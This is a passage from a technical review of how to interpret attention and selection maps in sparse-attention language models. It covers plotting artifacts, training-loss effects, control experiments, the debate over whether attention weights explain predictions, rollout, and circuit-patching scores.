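| Method | Pixel on the diagonal | Pixel to its left |
|---|---|---|
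| Keep every sixteenth row and column | line missing | line missing |
| Average of the 256 cells | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Maximum of the 256 cells | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum along each row, averaged over the 16 rows | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Keeping only every sixteenth row and column of an attention map erases the line made by a previous-token head, because a token and its predecessor can't both be at kept positions. Lines at distances of 16, 32 or 48 tokens survive. A head that reads 16 tokens back would appear as a line one pixel from the diagonal, where a viewer expects a previous-token head.

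Averaging preserves the line but makes it nearly invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Of the 16 strong cells in each strip of rows, 15 fall in the diagonal pixel, so that pixel's value is 15·0.9/256, or about 0.05.

Taking the maximum keeps the 0.9 but thickens the line to two pixels, because the remaining strong cell falls in the pixel to the left. It also makes sparse maps look denser than they are. If every query had one strong edge to a random earlier token, those edges would occupy about 0.02 percent of the cells but brighten roughly 6 percent of the pixels.

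The method in the last row of the table is usually the better choice because its result is easy to interpret. For example, it can show that these 16 queries give, on average, 84 percent of their attention to these 16 tokens. None of the methods preserves the exact distance. To check a line, one can plot a few hundred tokens at full resolution or use the original map to compute the mean weight at each distance.

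### Colour scales and averages

Zan and colleagues plotted their attention weights on a linear scale that stops at 0.001, to make weak long-range attention visible. The largest weight in the map for layer 26 is about 0.26, so cells that differ by a factor of 260 can have the same colour. If the scale ran up to 0.26, weak attention would be hard to see, because a weight of 0.001 would be one shade above black on a display with 256 shades.

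Their overview maps also average over heads, which makes a clipped scale harder to interpret. In a layer with 128 heads, a weight of 0.9 in a single head becomes 0.007 in the average. This is still above the scale's limit of 0.001, so the cell looks as bright as one with a high weight in all 128 heads. Clipping usually shows up as large areas in the top colour. Printing each panel's maximum and redrawing the map on a logarithmic scale will reveal the problem, and panels meant for comparison need the same scale.

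Averaging attention maps over inputs can combine behaviours that never occur together. If a head attends only to the previous token in half of the texts and only to the first token in the other half, its average map has a diagonal line and a left-hand column of equal strength. A head that splits its attention equally between the two tokens in every text would produce the same map.

Averaging attention maps over texts of different lengths also blurs patterns. If the program aligns the texts at the first token, attention to a question at the end is spread across many columns. If it aligns them at the end, the attention sink is spread out instead. Plotting several individual maps next to the average is enough to catch both errors.

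### Selections that the design forces

A band along the diagonal or a solid column at the left edge of a selection map may appear only because the design requires those tokens to be selected. *SpotAttention* (2026), which adds a block selector to trained dense models, always includes the start of the text and a window of recent tokens. In LongCat Sparse Attention, required tokens take up just over half of the selection budget.

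Compulsory selection can also hide a pattern. In the key-value task, all 88 tokens of the question lie within the window and are always selected, so the selection map could not show whether the indexer would have chosen them. The weight map showed that the question's tokens attend strongly to the question itself.

One check is to compute the indexer's scores for the compulsory tokens as well and see whether it would have selected them without being forced to. These scores are informative in LongCat's models because Zan and colleagues trained the indexer to imitate attention over the compulsory tokens too. Lai and colleagues did a stricter test by training a version of MiniMax's model without the compulsory window, and its indexer still selected nearby tokens often. The final design still forces the selection of the query's own block, so only selections of the blocks before it count as evidence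 of a learned preference.

Dense models also attend to nearby tokens. In the dense version of LongCat-Flash-Lite, the first tokens and the recent window together received about 83 percent of the attention, averaged over layers. The selection map is not evidence for this, since it would contain the same band even if the model gave recent tokens no attention.

### Block edges

In a model that selects blocks, bright patches have straight edges at multiples of the block size. MiniMax's indexer selects a block based on its highest-scoring token, but the patch does not show which token that was. The design of Yuan and colleagues makes the important token even harder to locate. It summarizes overlapping stretches of text, and a summary that straddles two blocks adds to the scores of both, so one important token near an edge can cause both blocks, 128 tokens in total, to be selected.

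The patches may still be partly real, since neighbouring keys tend to have similar importance in dense attention, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues chose blocks. Inserting filler after the first token can separate this similarity from the effect of the blocks, because it shifts the later tokens relative to the block boundaries without changing the distances between them.

Suppose a MiniMax model selects the block from 129 to 256 because of the token at position 250. With 64 tokens of filler in front, that token moves to position 314, in the block from 257 to 384, which covers tokens 193 to 320 in the original numbering. Only tokens 193 to 256 are in the selected block both times. Shifts of 16, 32 and so on up to 112 narrow the range to 16 tokens, provided the same token keeps determining which block is selected. If the patch stays at the same absolute position whatever the shift, the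 text did not produce it.

Changing the block size requires more work, because the model has to work well at each size. Lai and colleagues trained versions with blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and the same total budget. Perplexity hardly changed, and the RULER scores at 32,000 tokens were 66.1, 65.3 and 64.6 respectively. The three models are therefore similar enough to compare their selection maps fairly, but the published results cover only their scores.

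### Weights rescaled over the selection

Weights in a sparse model tend to be larger than in dense attention, because softmax divides the same total of 1 among fewer tokens. If the selected tokens would have received a share $c$ of the dense attention, then

$$\alpha^{\text{sparse}}_{t,i}=\frac{\alpha^{\text{dense}}_{t,i}}{c}\qquad\text{for every selected token } i$$

This assumes that the queries and keys are the same in both cases. In the key-value task, $c$ was between 0.95 and 0.98 on average, so the rescaling added only 2 to 5 percent. But Zan and colleagues computed $c$ from weights averaged over heads, and $c$ can be far smaller for a single head.

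In the extreme case, a head scores all 131,072 tokens equally, so dense attention would give each a weight of 1/131,072. If the indexer selects only 2,048 tokens, each of those gets 1/2,048, which is 64 times as much, and the rest get zero. The head then appears to favor the selected tokens, but the difference in weight comes entirely from the indexer's selection.

The rescaling can also push a head over a fixed threshold. A head with an average dense weight of 0.06 on the previous token would miss the threshold of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used for slashes. If its selected tokens held half of the dense attention, its measured weight would be 0.12 and it would pass. Multiplying each row by its own $c$ corrects the error. Ratios between two selected tokens in the same row need no correction, because the rescaling affects both equally.

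### One selection counted several times

Each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 makes one selection of tokens for all 128 of its heads, so if they can all attend to the same section heading, that agreement is part of the design. Each head computes its own attention weights, however, so it would be informative if many of them gave the heading a high weight.

LongCat's models extend the sharing to pairs of adjacent layers. Zan and colleagues copied the index scores and the selection map from the first layer of a pair to the second, so the two panels in their figure agree perfectly. A model with 28 attention layers makes 14 selections for each query.

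They also measured the overlap between adjacent layers in the dense model, where layers do not share a selection. For queries near the end of 8,192-token texts, adjacent layers had 57 percent of their 2,048 most-attended tokens in common, compared with about 29 percent expected by chance. When one layer copies another's selection, the overlap is 100 percent. The high overlap that Bai and colleagues found did not come from copying, because each layer in their measurement ran its own indexer.

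Neighbouring queries can share selections too. Qi and colleagues speed up DSA by giving 4, 8 or 16 consecutive queries a common bank of about 4,000 to 16,000 candidate tokens, from which each query selects its own 2,048. The queries may therefore all omit a token only because it was not in the bank. In Hu and colleagues' proposed improvement on Native Sparse Attention, some tokens reuse a nearby token's entire block selection.

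The symptom in all these cases is suspiciously close agreement, such as identical rows or maps. An investigator has to read the model's configuration and inference code to find out how many separate selections it makes, and count those rather than the rows or maps.

### What an indexer copies from its training target

An indexer that learns to imitate attention reproduces all of its patterns, not only the sinks discussed earlier. Zan and colleagues found that the index scores closely follow the dense weights, including the bright first column and diagonal, so the two maps are not independent evidence.

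The selection map can also preserve a sharp pattern from a single head but lose a diffuse one, because the indexer copies a target that merges many heads. The target in *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines 128 heads, so a head that gives 0.9 to one token contributes 0.007 to that token's share of the total. This is well above 1/2,048, so fewer than 2,048 tokens can have a share that large, and an indexer that copied the target perfectly would always select the token. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens contributes only 0.000008 to each, so whether the indexer selects those tokens depends almost entirely on the other heads.

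Other ways of merging give different maps from the same attention. Suppose two layers share an indexer, and token A gets a weight of 0.3 in both, while token B gets 0.5 in one and 0 in the other. Bai and colleagues prove that training a shared indexer on several layers is equivalent to training it to imitate their average, which ranks A (0.3) above B (0.25). Qi and colleagues instead use the maximum to merge groups of neighbouring queries, a rule that would rank B first with 0.5. Averaging favours tokens on which the layers agree, so a selection map from a model that uses it will show more agreement than the underlying attention has.

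After the warm-up, most of these indexers compute their loss only over the selected tokens, so the loss does not directly penalize leaving out a token that should have been selected. Adding the same amount to all the selected scores would also leave the loss unchanged. A gap in the map can therefore be left over from the warm-up. Comparing the selection with recomputed dense attention, as in the recall measures described earlier, would reveal such a gap.

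In some models, the loss also affects how sharp the pattern is:

- *SpotAttention* selects blocks until their probabilities reach a set total, so a more peaked distribution needs fewer blocks. The choice between an imitation loss over all tokens and one over the selected tokens determines the shape of this distribution, and with it how well the selection extrapolates.
- *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trains indexers for four Llama 3 models with a penalty on the size of the index scores and a further term for their entropy. Scores close to zero for most tokens are what the penalty rewards, so they are weak evidence that the model needs few tokens.

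### When the main model adapts to the loss

An imitation loss falls when the indexer improves, but it also falls when the main attention becomes easier to imitate. If the main attention gave every token equal weight, an indexer that gave every token the same score would match it perfectly. The loss would be zero, even though uniform attention would be of little use to the model.

In Lai and colleagues' pilot model, gradients from the imitation loss could at first pass through the indexer's inputs into the rest of the model. When this loss had a large weight, occasional gradient spikes made the prediction loss diverge within a few hundred steps. A smaller weight kept training stable, but scores on standard short-context benchmarks gradually declined.

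They then stopped the gradient at the indexer's input, so the imitation loss could change only the indexer. Training remained stable at the loss weights that had caused divergence, and benchmark scores no longer declined. They attribute the earlier decline to the imitation loss pushing the main model toward simpler attention that the indexer could imitate more easily.

The experiment is good evidence that the imitation loss harmed the main model, but they did not measure the simplification they propose as the explanation. It is also not obvious that the signal would cause simplification, because the final recipe holds the target fixed at each training step. A signal that passes only through the indexer's inputs would therefore reward internal vectors that help the indexer predict the target, but would not directly reward a simpler target. Comparing the entropy of the main attention with and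 without the gradient stop would help settle the question.

Researchers looking for patterns can check whether the training code has a gradient stop. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one, and *Dynamic Sparse Attention* avoids the problem by freezing the main model. Without a gradient stop or a frozen main model, unusually simple or uniform attention could be a side effect of the loss. Even a gradient stop doesn't isolate the main model completely, because the model still learns to predict text from whatever the indexer selects.

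### Selection that decays into a window

Ordinary text prediction can also distort selection, because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. Yuan and colleagues gave Native Sparse Attention a separate window branch for this reason. They argue that local patterns adapt faster in training and can dominate it, which would keep the other branches from learning to use distant text.

Hu and colleagues saw local attention in their model without a window branch, which supports this concern. A footnote describes it as selective attention degrading into window attention, but they do not say how many heads or layers it affected. In such a model, a band along the diagonal of the selection map is a learned pattern, but it shows where prediction is easiest to improve and is not evidence that selection has found something important.

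They suspect that a window branch causes a different problem, by offering a shortcut that makes the model rely less on selection. On their hardest retrieval task, the model without a window scored 58.0 percent at 4,000 tokens and 30.6 percent at 8,000, compared with 43.2 and 11.6 percent for the full design. The easier tasks do not show the same advantage. For example, the score for finding a number in 4,000 tokens fell from 98.0 percent with the window to 92.6 percent without it. Removing the window therefore seems to make some of the selection local, while the rest does more of the difficult retrieval.

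One can detect the decay by measuring what share of the freely chosen blocks falls within the range a window would cover. In the original design, a query at the end of an 8,192-token text freely chooses 13 of 125 blocks. Six of the 125 lie within the last 512 tokens, so the share would be about 5 percent if selection were random and 46 percent if all six were selected. Tracking this share over training would show whether selection was local from the start or became local later.

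### Controls

Five controls cover most of these errors. A single one is rarely enough, because each leaves some explanations untouched.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the same architecture | If the pattern is absent, the mask, the forced selections and the plot cannot produce it alone | Whether the data, the loss or chance produced it in training |
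| Shuffled or random tokens | If the pattern disappears, position alone is not enough to produce it | Which feature of the text matters, and whether the strange input disrupted a real mechanism |
| Different block size or offset | If the pattern moves with the text, the block grid did not create it | Forced selections and effects of the loss |
| Second training seed | If the pattern recurs, it is not an accident of one run | Any error that both runs share, such as a forced block or the same loss |
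| Dense model of the same size | If the dense model has the pattern, sparse selection is not needed to produce it | Whether both models have it for the same reason |

Plots of untrained models need a fixed colour scale, because attention in these models is nearly even and a scale that adapts to each panel would turn small random differences into bright shapes. Another useful test is to keep the trained main model and replace only the indexer with an untrained one. If a pattern in the weight map survives, the learned selection did not cause it. A pattern's disappearance is only weak evidence that the learned selection caused it, because the model may perform very badly with an untrained indexer.

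Shuffling keeps the same tokens in a new order, while random sampling also changes which tokens occur. If a bright column follows the full stops to their new positions after shuffling, it depends on the token rather than its position. The slashes that Cheng and colleagues found stayed in the same place even on random tokens, which suggests that they depend on position.

There is no reason to expect the same head to play the same role in a model trained from a second seed, so an investigator has to search that model for a matching head. The best match among thousands will look good even if the pattern is accidental. The search needs a baseline, such as the best match for a made-up pattern of similar shape. It is also better to describe the pattern as a rule before looking at the second model.

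The comparison with a dense model is most informative when there are two sparse models, one trained from scratch and one converted from a dense model. Lai and colleagues have all three. Their converted model was dense for the first 2.6 trillion of its 3 trillion training tokens. A pattern shared by the dense and converted models but missing from the one trained from scratch would probably be left over from dense training, while one found only in the two sparse models would suggest that selection or its training loss produced it. Lai and colleagues say their indexer's maps recover the main structures expected of dense attention, but they do not show the dense model's maps for comparison, so this test has yet to be done for the stripes.

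## Whether attention weights show which inputs matter

A pattern that survives these controls is a real feature of how a head distributes its attention, but it may not show which input words the model's output depends on. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly using small text classifiers. Tests of whether sparse attention settles the question have had mixed results, even though a weight of exactly zero appears to rule a word out.

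### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models built around a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a state vector at each position. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

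In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They compared the weights with the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and with leave-one-out, the change in the output when the word is removed. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

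On IMDb film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. In nearly all the datasets, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the poor agreement, because its state at one word can contain information about all the others.

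They also expected that different weights would give a different prediction. To test this, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but alternative weights that focused on words such as "was" gave the same prediction. The search succeeded for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

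Simple arithmetic explains part of this result. If three states are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a weighted average of 1. Different weights can usually produce the same average when a text has more tokens than a state has components. A classifier with two possible answers allows even more alternatives, because it reduces its input to one number.

### Alternatives that a whole model can learn

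Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats the weights as if they were independent of the model. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" focused on the classification tasks and first tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so changing the weights there proves little. The paper also trained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much the weights normally vary. They varied a lot for records without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less surprising.

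They then trained a whole model, the adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. For each text, it minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original model $b$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours weights that differ from the original's. Finally, they gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too.

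The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The adversary shown is the one with $\lambda=0.001$.

| | Film reviews | Short sentences about films | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Same model with equal weights | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.706 | 0.899 |
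| Adversary | 0.905 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.938 |
| Word-by-word model with equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word model with the original's weights | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word model with the adversary's weights | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On film reviews, the adversary did as well as the original with very different weights, even under the stricter rule. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69 for weights with no word in common. But the word-by-word model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights on both film datasets.

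The two findings are compatible if the adversary moved information between positions. Its state at "was" could contain the information about "waste" that the model needs. The weights would then correctly show which states the model reads, but not which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights show which inputs matter depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation gives people a reasonable account of a decision, and other accounts do not refute it. A faithful explanation describes how the model reached its output, and they accept that other possible accounts are a reason for caution in this case. Reverse-engineering needs a faithful explanation, so Jain and Wallace's concern fully applies.

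Whether attention weights show which inputs matter remains unsettled in theory. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention weights and isolate a component they call "efficient attention", which they say has a causal role in predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

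### Testing sparse attention directly

Jain and Wallace hoped that hard, sparse attention would be more transparent, because the selected inputs would be responsible for the output by construction. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, judging whether short sentences are positive, and telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They used a BiLSTM and a two-layer transformer with one head per layer.

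They compared softmax with sparsemax and varied the sparsity with the function sparsegen, which is equivalent to dividing the scores by $1-\lambda$ and then applying sparsemax. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the adversary's.) A larger $\lambda$ concentrates the weights. For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0 from the first section, a $\lambda$ of 0 gives the usual sparsemax weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while a $\lambda$ of 0.5 doubles the scores and gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

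Meister and colleagues measured how attention correlates with the importance of input words, and separately with that of the internal states at the same positions. The table gives Kendall's τ for gradient-based importance.

| | Words: reviews | Words: posts | Words: sentences | States: reviews | States: posts | States: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
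| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention identifies the important states in the BiLSTM very well. This is partly automatic, because a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the average and so has zero gradient. But the attention weights still correlate much less with the importance of words, so an investigator can't infer which words matter from knowing which states do.

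This is because each state depends on many words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words influence a state, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For film reviews, the average was 0.71 in the BiLSTM with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In the transformer, it was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax.

They also repeated the adversary experiment. When they kept the trained BiLSTM fixed and pushed its attention away from the original, accuracy on film reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a new model to have different attention from the original, accuracy stayed at 0.90. They infer that the new model spreads information differently across its hidden states, which supports the explanation above for Wiegreffe and Pinter's results.

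Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention a less plausible explanation of a model's behaviour. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as they increased $\lambda$. They suggest that a model with sparse attention compensates by mixing more words into each state.

The evidence that sparsity does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. Across both importance measures, all three tasks and both models, switching from softmax to sparsemax lowered the correlation with words in seven comparisons and raised it in five. The measure of mixing fell in five of six comparisons, although it should have risen if sparsity caused more mixing.

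Meister and colleagues report a negative correlation between $\lambda$ and how evenly importance is spread over the input words (−0.935 for the BiLSTM on film reviews). By their definition, a larger $\lambda$ means sparser attention, so the correlation implies that importance is concentrated on fewer words when attention is sparser. They conclude the opposite, so either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong. This error does not affect their finding that importance is widely spread at every level of sparsity.

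They mention a contrary result from 2020, when Marcos Treviso and André Martins used a different measure and found that sparse attention did help explain decisions. None of these studies has a correct answer to compare with, because gradients and leave-one-out only estimate importance.

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each input was a mosaic of nine small pictures, and only one of them, showing a car, a plane or a bird, determined the label. The model gave this picture the highest score in 79.8 percent of mosaics with softmax and 91.4 percent with sparsemax, while its accuracy stayed near 95 percent. When attention averaged features from a later layer instead of the pictures themselves, sparsemax did no better than softmax (85.5 percent compared with 86.2).

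The network computed these features separately for each picture, so mixing can't explain the lack of improvement. Pandey and colleagues also show that a model can be right every time while attending to the wrong part in about a third of cases. For instance, it can treat one of the three relevant classes as background and still recognise it from what the other classes lack. Sparsity can improve attention in such a task, but neither sparsity nor high accuracy guarantees that the model attends to the relevant part.

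### What an exact zero proves

If an attention weight is exactly zero, the head moves no content directly from the attended token to the attending one in that layer. The input word can still affect the result, because its information can arrive through a third token.

The three tokens "cup", "fell" and "it" are enough to show the difference. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and each token holds a single number: 10 for "cup" and 0 for the other two. Each layer adds the weighted average of the numbers a token reads to the number it already holds. These are the attention weights:

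| Reading token | cup | fell | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "fell" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Layer 1, "it" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, "it" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The attention weight from "it" to "cup" is zero in both layers, but the final number at "it" still depends entirely on "cup". In the first layer, "fell" receives 0.8·10 = 8 from "cup", and in the second, "it" receives 0.9·8 = 7.2 from "fell". If "cup" had started at −10, "it" would have ended at −7.2.

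The second-layer map correctly shows that the head read position 2, labelled "fell", but by then that position held a number that came from "cup".

### Weighing each token by what it contributes

As attention sinks show, weights can mislead even within a single layer, because the output also depends on the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head as

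$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$, computed with the matrix $W^V$ and bias $b^V$, after the head's output matrix $W^O$ has transformed it. Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3, almost four times as much.

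They applied this to the 144 heads of BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gave high weights to the token that separates two passages, but this token contributed little because its vectors were short. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separator tokens, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. Accounting for vector length therefore makes the most difference for tokens that act as attention sinks. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors without giving them lower weights. In a translation model, words could be matched with their translations more accurately using the lengths than using the weights.

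This measure is easy to add to a recording and removes many false leads. However, two contributions of length 0.3 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may not affect later layers. The measure also covers only one layer at a time, so in the example above it would still be zero for "cup" in the row for "it".

### Following information through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the input. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves along an edge. Multiplying the layers together, as Lei and colleagues did to count paths, then gives an estimate of how much one token contributes to another:

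$$\hat A^{l}=0.5\,A^{l}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\cdots\hat A^{2}\hat A^{1}$$

$A^l$ is the attention map of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ again stands for each token's own earlier state. In the example, after the first layer, half of "fell" comes from its own earlier state and half from attention, which gives 0.4 for "cup" and 0.6 for "fell". In the second layer, "it" takes 0.45 from "fell" and 0.55 from itself, so its rollout is 0.45·0.4 = 0.18 for "cup", 0.45·0.6 = 0.27 for "fell" and 0.55 for "it". Rollout shows the influence of "cup", which neither map does, but it puts the share at 18 percent when the number at "it" comes entirely from "cup".

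The error comes from the method's assumptions. Rollout ignores the lengths and directions of the vectors, so it counts the zeros from "fell" and "it" as information. It also assumes that every token keeps exactly half of its earlier state, that all heads matter equally, and that the feed-forward layers don't change a token's importance.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a token for unknown words and ranked the words by the effect on the prediction. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. In the first layer, where little mixing has occurred, the correlation with raw attention was 0.69. But in a pretrained language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, raw attention and rollout both correlated with gradients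 at only about 0.1. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the evaluation for relying on importance scores from the network itself, without an independent benchmark.

The models in these experiments let tokens attend in both directions. In a model with a causal mask, early tokens can pass information along many more paths, so Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour them without a correction. Sinks would add to this bias, because rollout counts a weight of 0.9 on an empty value vector as 45 percent of the information in the reading token's new state. Using Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths instead of the weights should reduce the bias from sinks.

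Exact zeros make rollout more useful because they can remove every path between two tokens. A zero entry in $R$ means that no content from the earlier token could have reached the later one, a much stronger conclusion than a zero in one map supports. The earlier token may still have had a slight effect, through the softmax denominator in the retrained models or by competing for a place in an indexer's selection.

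### How far the results apply to retrained language models

The classifier results only partly apply to the language models that Draye and colleagues retrained. A BiLSTM mixes information between words before attention is applied, and no attention map shows this mixing. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so the maps from all layers together include every route. Retraining makes all of these maps sparse. Meister and colleagues describe sparsity only in the attention over the encoder's outputs, so the mixing inside their encoder may have remained dense.

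Whether different attention weights can produce the same output also depends on the task. Many different words in a film review can support the same yes-or-no answer. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so different weights are less likely to leave all of them unchanged, although nobody has measured how much less likely in the retrained models.

Retraining reduces the number of paths by very different amounts in the two models. The retrained GPT-2 has about 0.07 open edges per query in each head, or 0.9 per token in a layer of 12 heads. Many pairs of tokens probably have no path between them, so a missing path could be informative. OLMo has about 1.1 open edges per query in each head, or about 35 per token in a layer of 32 heads. Two such layers could connect a token to as many as 1,225 others, more than the 512 in its input. The real number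 is lower because many edges will lead to the same tokens, but after 32 layers most earlier tokens will probably have some path to the output.

Draye and colleagues tested their circuits by activation patching, which is better evidence about mechanisms than a correlation with gradients. Their prompt pairs differ in selected words, so the experiments show which heads carry that difference to the answer, but not how well the open edges identify the important words in ordinary text. Barez and colleagues list interpretable attention patterns as the benefit of this kind of training and the need for fine-tuning as its main limitation. If the patterns don't identify important inputs, that would be at least as serious a limitation.

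Newer experiments test language models rather than classifiers, but not sparse language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) shifts 16 to 24 percent of the attention in dense models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Changing attention directly addresses the weakness of correlations, but it does not show whether retraining changes the relation between attention and inputs.

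A direct test would replace each word of a text in turn, in GPT-2 before and after retraining, and rank the words by how much the next-token probabilities change. It would then compare each version's ranking with its raw attention and with rollout. If Meister and colleagues are right that sparse attention leads a model to mix more words into each state, raw attention should agree less with the ranking after retraining. Rollout might still agree well, because it accounts for the mixing that a single attention map leaves out.

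## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervention

Changing the words of a text shows which inputs affect a model's output, but not which heads and edges carry the effect. Identifying those requires changing something inside the model while it runs. The details of the change matter because the same head can look essential or irrelevant depending on what replaces its output.

### From a pattern to a test

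In an example from the first section, a model reads "The cup fell because" and should prefer "it" to "he" as the next word. Suppose an attention map shows a head at "because" reading from "cup", and an investigator suspects a small circuit built around this edge. A test would go as follows:

1. Write down what the pattern predicts, including what should stay the same. If the circuit carries the information that the subject is a thing and not a person, disabling it should weaken the preference for "it" over "he". The model should still expect a pronoun.
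2. Choose a clean input and an altered one that differ only in the relevant respect. "The boy fell because" is suitable if it has the same number of tokens, because each position then has an exact counterpart in the other sentence.
3. Choose a measure of the output, such as the logit difference explained below.
4. Intervene, either by disabling the circuit or by disabling everything else.
5. Repeat the intervention on random edges that match the proposed ones in number and total weight.

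A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.0 means that "it" is about 20 times as likely as "he". A change that raises both logits equally leaves the difference the same, so the difference measures only the model's preference between the two words. It can miss an intervention that makes both words far less likely, so recording the probabilities as well is useful.

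Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean input and −1.0 on the altered one. The investigator runs the clean input again, keeps the proposed circuit intact, and gives every other component the output it had on the altered input. If the logit difference is now 2.6, the score is

$$\frac{M_{\text{circuit}}-M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{altered}}}=\frac{2.6-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=\frac{3.6}{4.0}=0.90$$

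where $M$ is the logit difference in each run. The circuit accounts for 90 percent of the gap between the two inputs.

This score becomes unreliable when the gap between the clean and altered results is small, as Barez and colleagues point out. If the logit difference were 0.5 on the clean input, 0.4 on the altered one and 0.6 with the circuit kept intact, the score would be 200 percent. Averages can mislead too, since a circuit that scores 50 percent on half of the prompts and 130 percent on the rest also averages 90 percent. Another score in their survey divides by the clean result, which gives 2.6/3.0, or 87 percent, in the main example. The two formulas disagree much more about a useless circuit. If the logit difference stayed at −1.0, the first score would be 0 and the second −33 percent, so a percentage can't be interpreted without knowing which formula produced it.

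Draye and colleagues used a 90 percent cut-off for the circuits in the copying task and their other tasks. They ranked components using a single pair of prompts, and repeating the analysis with scores averaged over many variants gave largely the same results. A circuit chosen to pass a threshold on one pair will do well on that pair, so the reported score should come from prompts that were not used to choose the circuit.

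Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with the same number of random components, but for edges this test is too easy. Most edges in a softmax map have almost no weight, so cutting ten of them would do almost nothing. The random edges should have the same total weight as the circuit's edges and come from the same layers. Edges to an attention sink are still a problem, because they have large weights but contribute very little to the output. Matching on the length of the weighted value vectors, the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, avoids this. With 99 random sets, cutting a circuit no different from them would do the most damage only once in 100 tests.

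Running the model once for every edge is impractical for large models. A common shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass:

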